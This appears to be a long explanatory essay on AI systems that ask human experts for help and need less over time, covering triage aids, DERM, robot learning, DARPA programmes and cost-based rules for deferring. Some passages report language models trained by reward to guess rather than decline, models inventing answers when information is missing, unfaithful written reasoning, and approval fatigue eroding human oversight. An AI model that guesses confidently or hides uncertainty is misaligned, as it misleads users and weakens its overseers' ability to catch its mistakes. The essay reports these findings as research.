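# Machines that ask human experts for help and need less of it over time

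## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Researchers in robotics and machine learning have long studied one way to put a machine to work before it is fully competent. The machine asks a human expert about decisions it cannot yet make well, learns from the answers, and asks less often as it improves. Early versions guided robots and simulated cars. More recent ones involve software agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the same reasoning now appears in medicine and defence. The approach is attractive because people can hand over work gradually, with an expert handling the decisions the machine still makes badly.

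In a hypothetical example, a hospital emergency department installs a triage aid, a program that reads a nurse's notes and sorts arriving patients by urgency. In the first month, the aid refers 80 of every 100 patients to a doctor and sorts the rest itself. The program stores each doctor's decision with the patient's details, and its developers retrain it on these records every week. By the sixth month it refers 35 of every 100 patients, and by the twelfth only 10. The managers conclude that the aid has learned to triage patients.

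Their conclusion rests on three claims: the aid can recognize when it needs help, help makes it better, and the need for help therefore falls. Each can fail separately. An aid that refers patients at random wastes the doctors' time and still handles patients it will misjudge. An aid that identifies its hard cases well may still learn nothing from the answers, so referrals stay near 80. Referrals can also fall for reasons unrelated to learning.

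*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) describes a robot or simulated vehicle that pauses when unsure, requests a demonstration, and retrains. It grows more confident in similar situations until it can do the entire task alone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) restates the idea for settings where some mistakes can't be undone, and proves that under certain assumptions a learner can become self-sufficient in them.

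Evidence on whether machines can detect when they need help is mixed. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), an exploring robot learned to alert a human more often in states where it predicted that help would be useful, though the test covered one task in one environment. The evidence from triage is less encouraging. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), language models followed patient conversations in stages and chose at each stage whether to commit to an urgency level or wait for more evidence. Three expert clinicians did the same for 50 conversations. They tended to wait longer than the models, and their choices agreed almost perfectly with the correct urgency levels. The best model's agreement with the correct levels was 0.295, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

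### The basic terms

The triage aid is a *learner*, a machine whose decisions improve with data and help. The doctor is the *expert*, whom some papers call a mentor, teacher, supervisor or operator. A *policy* is the rule either of them uses to pick an action in each situation. The learner builds its own policy from *training data*, which are recorded situations and decisions. A *query* is the learner's request for the expert's decision or advice. The *query rate* is the share of decisions on which the learner asks, and in the hospital it falls from 80% to 10%.

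In the model that Plaut and colleagues use, the learner sees the expert's action only when it asks for help. Likewise, when the triage aid sends a patient to the waiting room without asking, no doctor's decision enters the training data, and the aid learns nothing from a mistake unless someone notices it.

An *intervention* occurs when someone notices that the learner needs help and the expert takes over or corrects it, whether or not it asked. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, separates systems in which the robot requests help from those in which the human decides when to take control. *Human burden* is the time and attention the expert spends helping the learner, measured in queries, interventions or minutes.

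A human *in the loop* must approve each of the machine's actions, while a human *on the loop* watches and can stop it. Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals began with a human in the loop. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that doctors reviewed every renewal order in the opening phase and that the company expected to move soon to full automation. That change would remove the approval step, but it leaves open whether anyone would stay on the loop. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked the state to halt the programme.

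*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a learner encounters in use and those in its training data. A triage aid trained on summer patients faces this when winter infections arrive. *Novelty* is the harder case, in which the training data included nothing of that kind, as with the first patients with a new disease.

*Calibration* is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated aid is right about 95 in 100 of the patients it sorts with 95% confidence. Research on triage has measured calibration far less thoroughly than ranking, which is a separate property. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and obtained a ranking score of 0.874. This means the models placed a patient who went on to deteriorate or need critical care above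 one who did not about 87% of the time. A model can rank patients this well while understating every patient's risk by half. The review lists poor reporting of calibration among the studies' main weaknesses, and a rule such as "refer when confidence is below 95%" depends on calibration.

### Three quantities that can fall

People who say that a machine needs less supervision may mean that it asks for help less often, that humans step in unasked less often, or that humans watch it less closely. One of these can fall while another rises.

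Humans can review fewer of a machine's decisions even if the machine asks for help just as often. DERM, a program made by Skin Analytics, assesses images of suspicious skin lesions for hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. It refers lesions that look malignant or premalignant to a hospital dermatologist and marks benign ones for discharge. In a case study, Skin Analytics (2024) described a pilot in which one of its own dermatologists also reviewed every case that DERM would have discharged, and announced that standard practice would drop this review. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital now describes DERM as identifying and discharging benign cases autonomously. Dropping the review reduces how many of DERM's own decisions a human sees, but does not by itself change how many lesions DERM refers.

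On a laboratory robot the pattern can be the reverse. As the policy improves, the operator intervenes less but still has to be there to watch. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms under an operator who placed the objects, watched each attempt and took over when the robot went wrong. The operator alone decided when to step in, so there was no query rate that could fall. The remaining failures may also be concentrated. One policy succeeded on 86% of attempts overall, but 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. An operator who watched less closely because of the overall success rate would also be less attentive in the positions where most failures occur.

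A fall in interventions is also hard to interpret without knowing the starting rate. In *ARMADA* (2025), a system for supervising several robots at once, the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation, compared with 8.8 for an older system called Sirius. But ARMADA began with more interventions than Sirius, partly because of its design, so it had more room to reduce them. *Training in Deployment* (2026) reports a similar decline on a robot assembly task and treats it as a lighter load on the supervisor rather than a separate measure of autonomy, which seems right.

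Experienced users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, require manual approval less often than new users but interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Instead of checking each step beforehand, they step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but the figures compare people with different amounts of practice and give little evidence of whether the agent itself improved.

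Watching is the hardest of the three to measure, because people can stop paying attention while still following the formal procedure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many actions stop looking closely at them. A log of such sessions still shows that a human approved every step.

### Competence and overconfidence

In its twelfth month, the triage aid might see 1,000 patients and refer 100 of them. If it has become competent, it might sort 98% of the other 900 correctly and make 18 mistakes. If it has only become more confident, it might sort 85% correctly and make 135 mistakes. The query rate is 10% in both cases. The second aid is also unlikely to correct itself, because it never refers the 135 patients it gets wrong.

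Chernova and Veloso saw a mild form of this in a driving simulator. Their learner steered a car through slower highway traffic and requested a demonstration whenever its confidence fell below a fixed threshold. After 1,008 demonstrations it stopped asking. Judged by its queries alone, it had finished learning, but in the test drive it spent 3.8% of the time in contact with other cars, while the human teacher hit none. A version with several self-adjusting thresholds stopped asking after 504 demonstrations and still collided 1.9% of the time. Collisions disappeared only when the researchers also let the teacher correct mistakes unasked. In that version the learner's requests produced 83% of all demonstrations, but the teacher's corrections made up 73% of the last hundred. The errors left at the end were largely ones the learner was confident about, so it would not have asked for help with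 them.

Training can produce the same silence on a larger scale. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) studied language models trained by trial and error to solve mathematics problems. On problems that had a solution, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, so guessing could only help. The training cut the rate at which models declined unanswerable problems, in some cases by 80% or more. Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward, largely reversed this effect. One model then declined 90% of a set of unanswerable problems instead of 2%, though accuracy on ordinary tests fell by up to seven percentage points. Declining to answer is not quite the same as asking an expert, but a system that no longer declines has little reason to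 ask for help.

An agent that has someone to ask but asks few questions can easily seem more capable than it is. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured necessary details in programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for requesting them. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of the database tasks when it had full information. When it had to decide when to ask, it obtained only 14% of the missing details and solved 5% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked more questions, obtained 61% of the details and solved 39% of the tasks. Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures describe early 2026.

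A query rate can also fall for less worrying reasons. According to *Act or Escalate?* (2026), underconfident models hand over decisions they could have made correctly. Such a model would ask less if its calibration improved, even if its skill stayed the same. Sometimes the designer imposes the fall. In *EAPO* (2025), a training method for language models, the chance that an outside adviser's reply reaches the model is 1 divided by the training step number, so at step 100 it is 1%, whatever the model has learned.

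To tell whether a machine is competent or overconfident, somebody has to check the decisions it made alone. In an evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded English health research group, dermatologists did this by reviewing DERM's proposed discharges. They overturned 754 (36%) and found seven cancers among them, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas. The reviewers were evidently far more cautious than DERM, but its referral rate could not have revealed those seven cancers.

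### Why consult experts, and why consult them less

Experts are most obviously useful where data are scarce. In *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, NICE, England's health technology assessor, sets conditions for the wider use of DERM, the AI system in the title. Skin cancer is rarer in patients with black or brown skin, and DERM's performance is less certain for them, so a health professional must also review their cases while hospitals gather evidence.

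Another reason to ask an expert is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Many learning methods find out which actions are bad by trying them, which works when the learner can recover. Plaut and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. An expert can warn the learner about a disastrous action before the learner ever tries it.

Experts also hold knowledge that nobody has written down. One of the database tasks in HiL-Bench asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining quick, and the database did not contain the cutoff in seconds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes an accountant who has never programmed in Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce, and catches the month-end case that the script mishandles. In that analysis, sessions led by novices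 in the subject reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for sessions led by people of intermediate skill or better. An AI model judged both expertise and success from transcripts, so the gap is approximate.

However, asking people for help takes time, and they are not always available. Trinh and colleagues remark that an agent that asks a person fifty questions during one task is slower than doing the work by hand. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018), a proposal from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities, describes the human as a valuable but finite source of information and proposes reducing human involvement as the machine's policy develops. It also notes that a machine may act faster than a person can react, which makes it hard to match the person's feedback to the right action.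 In medicine, the concern is a shortage of experts, and papers prepared for a NICE committee present AI triage of skin lesions as a way to free dermatologists for higher-risk patients. Asking can also be impossible, as when a drone's radio link has failed.

These pressures exist whether or not the machine has improved. A hospital short of doctors has the same reason to want fewer referrals from a poor triage aid as from a good one. A designer might also have aims other than making the machine ask less. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has promoted a vision of machines as lasting partners to human experts.

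## DARPA's vision of machines as partners

Human-machine symbiosis is DARPA's term for people and computers working on a problem together, each doing the parts they do best. *Intelligent Partnership in War* (Vincent Carchidi, Forecast International, 2025) traces the idea to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1962 became the first head of the agency's Information Processing Techniques Office. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) takes the word from biology, where it describes unlike organisms that live together and depend closely on each other. His example was a fig tree that cannot reproduce without a particular insect, whose larva in turn feeds inside the tree.

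Licklider based his argument partly on a record he kept of his working hours in 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding information and plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments to a common measure, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He acknowledged that one person was an inadequate sample, but concluded that machines could do most of this preparatory work better than people. He also wanted computers to help while events were still unfolding, because a commander who formulated a problem one day, spent the next with a programmer and waited until the following week for an answer would get it after the battle had ended.

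In the partnership he imagined, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer retrieved information, ran models and displayed the output. People would also handle very unlikely situations, which matter because there are many of them. If 1,000 independent mishaps each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on a given day, the chance of at least one is about 10%. When the computer had no routine for a situation, a person would fill the gap, either in that one solution or in the program itself. A gap filled in the program would not need filling again. This comes close to a machine that needs less help over time, except that a person would amend the program.

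### People as teachers

By the early 2000s DARPA wanted machines that could do some of this amending themselves. It awarded five-year contracts to Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute SRI International under a programme later called Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) (DARPA, 2003). Carnegie Mellon's assistant was meant to help managers handle email, organise meetings and allocate office space, learning from its user's behaviour and explicit advice. SRI's assistant, CALO, was meant to handle routine tasks and help when something unexpected happened.

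DARPA's *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*, a programme page from the 2000s, observed that command centres needed hundreds of staff to support a few decision-makers, and suggested that software assistants could make such large staffs unnecessary. The assistants would replace the staff whose work they took over, but the commander who advised an assistant would remain, and DARPA set no target for how much advice it should eventually need.

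Parts of the programme went into the Army's Command Post of the Future, which combines different streams of data in one display, according to DARPA's later retrospective, *Personal Assistant That Learns (PAL)*. SRI's history of CALO, *Artificial intelligence*, describes a $150 million effort that involved more than 300 researchers and led to Siri, the voice assistant. Neither outcome shows how much help the assistants needed after months of use.

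Another DARPA effort, Integrated Learner, aimed to reduce the amount of teaching people had to do. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the software was meant to learn a general plan from one example shown by a person. One possible use was preparing air tasking orders, which assign missions to aircraft.

The Bootstrapped Learning programme went further in treating the machine as a pupil. *Bootstrapped Learning* (Oblinger, 2006), a presentation by the programme's manager, proposed an "electronic student" that would learn through the methods people use with each other, including explanation, demonstration and feedback. The teacher would already have the skill and need a way to pass it on, whereas most machine learning is meant to discover something its users do not know.

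In Oblinger's main example, an intelligence officer suspects that people are moving bomb materials from one truck to another, and teaches a fleet of drones to look for this. The officer can't order the drones to report such transfers, because they don't know what one is, so the officer teaches them through lessons that build on each other. The drones learn what the rear of a truck is, then that a transfer involves two parked trucks with their rears close together, and later how to photograph the inside of a truck.

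The programme's test measured both learning and dependence on help. If the machine failed a lesson, it could look up the answer and continue, so that one early failure did not spoil everything that followed. The examiners recorded the share of lessons it solved without doing so. They also compared its improvement on the final problems with that of people who had taken the same course:

relative improvement = (machine's score after − machine's score before) ÷ (humans' score after − humans' score before)

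If a course has eight lessons and the machine solves six, its share is 75%. If its score on the final problems rises from 10 to 40, while the human students' average rises from 20 to 80, its relative improvement is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. A machine that looked up most of the answers therefore could not pass as a good learner on its final score alone. The share of lessons solved is similar to one minus a query rate, but it applies to a single course, and the count restarts with each new subject.

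Nextgov's *DARPA leads new AI research* (2007) reported that the programme was meant to spare the military from having to send drones back to base for reprogramming and months of testing whenever a mission changed. SRI had won a $10 million contract for the first 15 months. Roger Mailler, a scientist there, wanted experts in the field to teach the drones instead, even if they knew nothing about programming. This would save programmers' time and shorten delays, but probably add to the experts' work, since they would have to teach the drones again each time the mission changed.

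### Three waves, and what people supply in each

In *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (Technica Curiosa, 2017), John Launchbury, then director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, divided the history of AI into three waves. Prabhakar presented the same waves in *Powerful But Limited* as director of the whole agency. A simple way to tell the waves apart is by what people have to give the machine.

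In the first wave, people supplied the rules. DARPA (2018) dated this wave to the 1960s through the 1980s. Launchbury's example was tax software, for which lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules that a computer can apply. Such programs reason well from the facts they receive but do not learn, and they cope badly with the physical world. In 2004 DARPA held a 150-mile desert race for driverless cars, and no car got further than eight miles. One difficulty was telling a rock from a shadow. Five cars finished the following year, after their designers had turned to machine learning.

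Machine learning defines the second wave, which began in the 1990s. People supply data, often examples they have labelled with the right answer. The program guesses an answer, compares it with the label, and adjusts its calculations slightly, repeating this many thousands of times. Launchbury said a program needs 50,000 to 100,000 examples to learn to recognize handwriting. He considered the results impressive on average but unreliable in individual cases. When an engineer added a carefully designed distortion, invisible to people, to a photograph of a panda, a vision system identified the animal as a gibbon with 99% certainty. A machine that asks for help only when its confidence is low would not ask about that photograph.

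The third wave, which DARPA's presentation labelled "emerging", would need much less data because people would supply context. Given a model of how a hand moves to form each digit, the machine could learn handwritten digits from one or two examples instead of thousands. It could also explain its conclusions. If asked why it had labelled a picture as a cat, it would point to the ears, paws and fur. A person who learned from the explanation that the machine had mistaken a blanket for fur could then correct the reason as well as the answer.

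Reducing the number of examples a machine needs from 50,000 to two would save people a lot of work, but mostly before the machine starts its job. It might still consult an expert every day after that, even though a machine trained on 100,000 examples might never ask.

### AI Next and the arrival of general models

In September 2018, DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a funding campaign based on the third wave that would invest more than $2 billion over several years in new and existing programmes. Steven Walker, the agency's director, wanted to turn computers from specialized tools into partners in problem-solving. He argued that existing systems had to be trained for every eventuality, which was impossible, and that machines should be able to recognize new situations and adapt to them. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* described future machines that would "function more as colleagues than as tools".

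Much of the campaign was less ambitious. DARPA hoped to automate office work, for example by completing security clearance checks in a week and approving software for use in a day. It also funded research on protecting machine learning from manipulated inputs and making it use less power. DARPA justified partnership by arguing that sensors and networks produce information faster than people can absorb it. It said machines that understood context would help soldiers make better decisions and let unmanned vehicles carry out missions "with high degrees of autonomy". DARPA wanted both closer collaboration with people and machines that could act largely without them, but it did not discuss how these goals might conflict.

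DARPA now lists its AI Next funding campaign as complete, but that does not mean machines have become colleagues.

General-purpose language models have since made the three waves harder to separate. Forecast International places them in the second wave, and their method fits that label because they learn statistical patterns from very large datasets. But they also do much of what Launchbury reserved for the third wave. He thought second-wave systems had minimal ability to reason and no new ability to carry knowledge from one field to another. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), a call for research proposals, describes agents built on current models as capable of reasoning, planning, following instructions and using tools.

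People also supply each of these models with data, correction and context. People wrote most of the training text for other purposes, so nobody had to label it. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, note that human reviewers then ranked ChatGPT's responses from worst to best, and that users can adapt such models with short pieces of text instead of retraining them.

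Some of the third wave's goals remain unmet. In the DICE document, DARPA says that models often invent an answer when critical information is missing instead of deferring or requesting more evidence. Trinh and colleagues saw similar behaviour in HiL-Bench. DARPA also reports that agents lose track of their roles over long tasks, and warns that a model's written reasoning may not be trustworthy. A model can now explain why it called something a cat, but the explanation may not describe how it reached the answer.

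DARPA says that several of these weaknesses have fundamental causes that larger models will not remove. It may be right, but it has an incentive to say so because it is seeking proposals for a new design. In 2018 it also expected contextual reasoning to require techniques beyond the second wave. Launchbury's scheme has held up better as a list of abilities that a machine partner would need than as a forecast of how researchers would achieve them.

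### What DARPA funds in 2026

DARPA still uses the word "symbiosis" in its budget. *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), a DARPA budget document, listed a project called Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis, for which Congress had added $25 million in fiscal year 2019. The budget for fiscal year 2026 includes a project of the same name, and part of that project is ANSR, which combines hand-written logic with machine learning. HigherGov, which summarizes government budgets and contracts, describes the project's purpose as trustworthy human-machine teaming and autonomous decision-making. But the project also covers supply chain forecasts, the detection of money laundering and the automatic repair of software flaws, so its budget would be a poor measure of what DARPA spends on human-machine partnership.

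Today's Information Processing Techniques Office has the same name as the one Licklider led, but gives his idea of symbiosis little prominence. In DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), a general call for proposals issued in June, the office asks for work on AI, computer security, and the resilience of large systems such as power grids. It wants AI that is energy-efficient, trustworthy and understandable to soldiers, and it hopes to reduce the risk that machines act against human interests. The call's descriptions of these areas do not mention symbiosis or teaming.

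Other parts of the agency still use these terms. In December 2025, DARPA's Strategic Technology Office included human-machine symbiosis in a long list of topics for new proposals. Sweetspot (2026), a contract listing service, describes DISCORD, a programme to generate military strategies quickly. One of its three parts aims to help people and AI collaborate better and make decisions faster. The idea seems less central than it was in 2018, although the wording of a few solicitations is weak evidence about a whole agency.

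With DICE, by contrast, DARPA wants large groups of AI agents to organize themselves, because a central planner could be slow or fail in combat. A person gives a mission to the agents within reach, and they pass it on. In one design DARPA gives as an example, each agent bids for a part of the mission that it can do and announces what remains, until the group has divided up all the work. If an agent fails, the others hold a new auction for its task. Software attached to each agent is meant to keep it to its role.

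The 36-month plan relies on simulations. In the first phase, 500 agents are to exchange 5,000 messages, and in the last, 100,000 agents are to exchange a million. A person reading one message per second without sleep would need more than 11 days to read a million. DARPA states that no human would direct every action but that the agents would remain "under human control". People could not approve each action at this scale, so control would have to come mainly from the mission they set and the limits they build into the agents beforehand.

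DICE would also change where a machine gets help. An agent that lacks information might wait for another agent that has it, so agents could ask people fewer questions only because they ask other machines more.

The military has practical reasons to want this. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* quotes the retired general David Petraeus and the scholar Isaac Flanagan, who wrote that each continuous Predator drone patrol had required nearly 150 people. DICE might help a few operators direct many more machines. Human effort per machine would then fall because the machines coordinate with each other, even if they learned nothing from their operators.

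| Programme | Dates | Aim | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Assistant that Learns | Began 2003, with five-year contracts | Assistants for commanders and managers | Advice and everyday use |
| Integrated Learner | One contract due to finish in September 2010 | Learning a general plan from one example | A demonstration |
| Bootstrapped Learning | Proposed 2006; first phase under way in 2007 | An "electronic student" that field experts can teach | A sequence of lessons |
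| AI Next | Announced 2018; now complete | Machines that reason in context and act as colleagues | Differs between programmes |
| DICE | Call issued June 2026; planned for 36 months | Large, self-organizing teams of agents | The mission and its limits |

### The Army's plan for command and control

Madison and colleagues, most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, describe the human side of such a partnership in more detail. They want to use interactive machine learning in command and control, the work of making military decisions and directing the forces that carry them out. Staff now plan in a fixed sequence of slow steps. The proposed software would suggest several courses of action, revise them in response to officers' criticism, and keep adjusting the plan as the battle changed.

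Officers could teach this system by giving instructions, demonstrating what they want, correcting a proposed action, rating a plan or choosing the better of two. What the system asks for would depend partly on the time available. It might ask for detailed comments when an officer has hours to spare, but only for a choice from a short list when the officer is under pressure.

The plan also gives staff new work. Some would check incoming data for errors and enemy deception, and others would make sure that the AI's recommendations were reliable. The researchers cite an experiment on team scheduling in which people and AI performed best when one person mediated between them. They suggest that the Army may need to select people with suitable traits, possibly including empathy, and train them to reason about uncertainty and judge how far to trust the machine. Staff would also have to keep learning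 because the AI's strengths and weaknesses would change.

Human help would sometimes be unavailable, because enemy jamming could cut off command posts and experienced officers move to new postings. The researchers therefore want software that can learn from many people, keep working with only one or two, and retain what departing staff have taught it. They expect small applications within about five years of the paper's publication in 2024 and more advanced systems by 2040. The paper is a research agenda and includes no test of a complete system.

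It also does not commit to reducing the human role, and how that role should change as AI becomes more capable is one of its open research problems. Yet it shares three authors, Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, with the 2018 Cycle-of-Learning proposal, which did call for reducing that role.

### Partnership and withdrawal

Licklider expected the partnership to end. He conceded that machines might one day surpass people at most mental work, and placed symbiosis in "a fairly long interim" before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He was forecasting the progress of machines in general, not proposing that a particular machine should consult its partner less as it learned.

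Licklider excluded a similar arrangement from his definition of symbiosis. In some "semi-automatic" systems, he wrote, designers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, leaving operators to do mainly the work that the designers had been unable to automate. The hospital triage aid fits this description, because its doctors handle only the patients it cannot yet sort. In symbiosis, people do certain work because they are good at it. A fall in referrals is progress for the triage aid, but Licklider's partnership would have failed if the computer stopped bringing hypotheses to its user for judgment.

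In a 2021 talk reported by MeriTalk, Timothy Grayson, then director of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, said that symbiosis between people and machines was "not getting rid of the role of the human". He wanted to give each the tasks it does best, and used ACE, a programme on AI in air combat, as his example.

Between them, DARPA and the Army researchers have proposed smaller staffs, less reprogramming, fewer training examples and fewer orders per machine, but in these documents neither promises that a machine will consult its experts less as it learns from them. Chernova and Veloso, among others, have proposed that, as have Waytowich and colleagues in Cycle-of-Learning.

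One system could still pursue both aims. A planning aid might learn how its commander likes supply routes arranged and stop asking about them, while continuing to ask which objective matters most. It would ask fewer questions overall, but the commander would still make the decisions that the partnership was meant to leave to people. If it also stopped asking about objectives, it would be making those decisions itself.

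## How a machine decides when to ask

A machine that can consult an expert needs a rule for choosing which decisions to bring to that expert. The simplest rule compares costs. Suppose a mistake costs L, a question costs c, and the machine would make a mistake with probability p if it acted alone. Acting alone then costs pL on average, while asking costs c. The machine should therefore ask when

p > c ÷ L

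If a mistake is 100 times as bad as having to ask a question, the machine should ask whenever its chance of error is above 1%. At a 3% chance of error, acting alone is on average three times as bad as asking, but at 0.5% it is only half as bad.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can decline to classify an input, an ability now called a reject option. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version, in which the system abstains when its expected loss from answering exceeds the penalty for abstaining. That penalty can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a triage aid could refer patients more readily on a quiet morning than when every doctor is busy. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject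 Option* (2021), Chow's rule also requires the penalty to be low enough to make abstaining worth considering. A machine choosing between two answers can pick the likelier one and be wrong at most half the time, so it should never ask if the penalty for asking is more than half the penalty for a mistake.

The rule depends heavily on the estimate of p. If the machine estimates a 0.2% chance of error when the true chance is 5%, it calculates an expected loss of 0.2 from acting alone. That is less than the loss of 1 from asking, so it doesn't ask, and it actually loses 5 on average. Over 1,000 such decisions it makes about 50 mistakes and loses 5,000, whereas it would have lost 1,000 by asking every time.

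A machine that overestimates its chance of error loses at most 1 per decision, the penalty for asking, whereas one that underestimates it can lose up to 99 more than it would have by asking. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer and reports better results on satellite and other remote-sensing images. Similarly, a triage aid that is overconfident about chest pain but not about sprains could refer chest pain cases at a lower estimated chance of error than it uses for sprains.

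Experts make mistakes too. If the expert errs with probability e, asking costs c plus eL, and the machine should ask only when

(p − e)L > c

If the expert is wrong 2% of the time, the machine in the example should ask when its own chance of being wrong is above 3%, instead of 1%. If both are wrong 5% of the time, the machine loses 1 by asking and gains nothing. Fewer questions are worth asking as a learner's error rate falls towards the expert's, which is one legitimate reason for its query rate to fall.

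### Estimating the chance of error

A machine cannot observe p, so its designers have to estimate it. The easiest estimate to obtain comes from the model's stated confidence. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, and the designer treats 100% minus the top score as the chance of error. The scores must add up to 100% across the answers the classifier already has, so a triage aid with three urgency levels will divide all its confidence among them even if someone gives it an invoice instead of a nurse's note. A language model can also write its confidence as a percentage. Training can make confidence even less reliable, as it did for the language models that Shi and colleagues rewarded for guessing. Developers can correct poorly calibrated confidence by comparing it with outcomes, but only if someone checks the decisions that the machine made alone.

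Another common method uses disagreement among several trained models. Developers train the models on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their proposed actions vary. If five models steering a car choose nearly the same angle, the car drives on, but if they range from hard left to hard right, it asks for help. Models trained on the same data can share a mistake, so they may agree on a wrong action. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show both a missed request and an unnecessary one in a driving simulator. When a car in front suddenly turned right, the expert saw a need to intervene, but the models agreed closely enough that the learner did not ask. On a later curve, the models disagreed enough to trigger a request, although the learner could by then drive it safely.

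A learner can also measure how far a new situation is from its training data, usually by finding the most similar recorded example. Chernova and Veloso used this kind of measure. It works well when a few numbers describe the situation, such as the positions of nearby cars, but Cai and colleagues note that it works poorly with richer observations such as camera images. Two photographs of the same road at noon and at dusk can differ in almost every pixel, while a child stepping off a kerb changes only a few. A situation can also be close to past data and still be one the learner handles badly, such as a familiar junction where it makes the same mistake every day. All of these signals are less reliable in situations of an entirely new kind.

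A robot can estimate its chance of finishing the whole task instead of judging one action at a time. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), a simulated delivery robot rehearsed its route many times in an internal model of the world before setting out. Its confidence was the share of rehearsals that met the target. Since this figure can go out of date on the way, the robot also compared its observations with the model's predictions. It added up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one it observed and rehearsed again if the total was below 5%.

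For example, suppose the model gives a 60% chance of seeing no craters ahead, 30% of seeing one, 8% of seeing two and 2% of seeing three. If the robot sees one crater, the outcomes less likely than that add up to 10%, so it continues. If it sees two, the only less likely outcome has a 2% chance, so the robot recalculates its chances and may choose another destination.

When the researchers moved the obstacles without the robot's knowledge, robots that reassessed themselves completed significantly more of their 100 deliveries than robots that assessed themselves only once. When nothing moved, the two did equally well. The test favored the method because the robot's internal model used the same rules of movement as the simulator and lacked only the new obstacles. A robot with a wrong model of how its wheels grip wet ground would predict its movements incorrectly and might still report high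 confidence.

Language models can apply the same idea to their own work. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a smaller model repeatedly updates its estimate of how likely it is to succeed eventually, and hands the task to a stronger model, rather than a person, when that looks worthwhile. There is a limit on how much worse the method can do than the best possible rule, but that limit depends on how well calibrated the estimates are. In simulations, the method failed as expected when calibration was poor, and the paper leaves open whether the signals from current language models are accurate enough.

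### DARPA's programme on machine competence

DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) announced a programme, Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), to build machines that assess their own performance and report it to people. Jiangying Zhou, the programme manager, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One reports that it can tell people from objects in these conditions with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the other reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts.

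The passenger needs both numbers. If the second car had made one error in 99 attempts, its true accuracy would probably be above 94%, so it would be the better choice. If it had made only ten attempts, a claim of 99% would mean little.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, asked contractors to enable machines to remember the conditions they had met and summarize their own behaviour in rules such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". The machines would combine these into statements of competence that people could understand. The results would be tested on military platforms in the final year. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*, SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems shared contracts worth $20.9 million.

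In DARPA's now completed CAML programme, a machine would report how well it was likely to perform, and a person would choose the machine for the job and decide how closely to supervise it. The programme's page, *CAML*, presents this as a way to turn tools into partners. The machine would not necessarily ask any questions.

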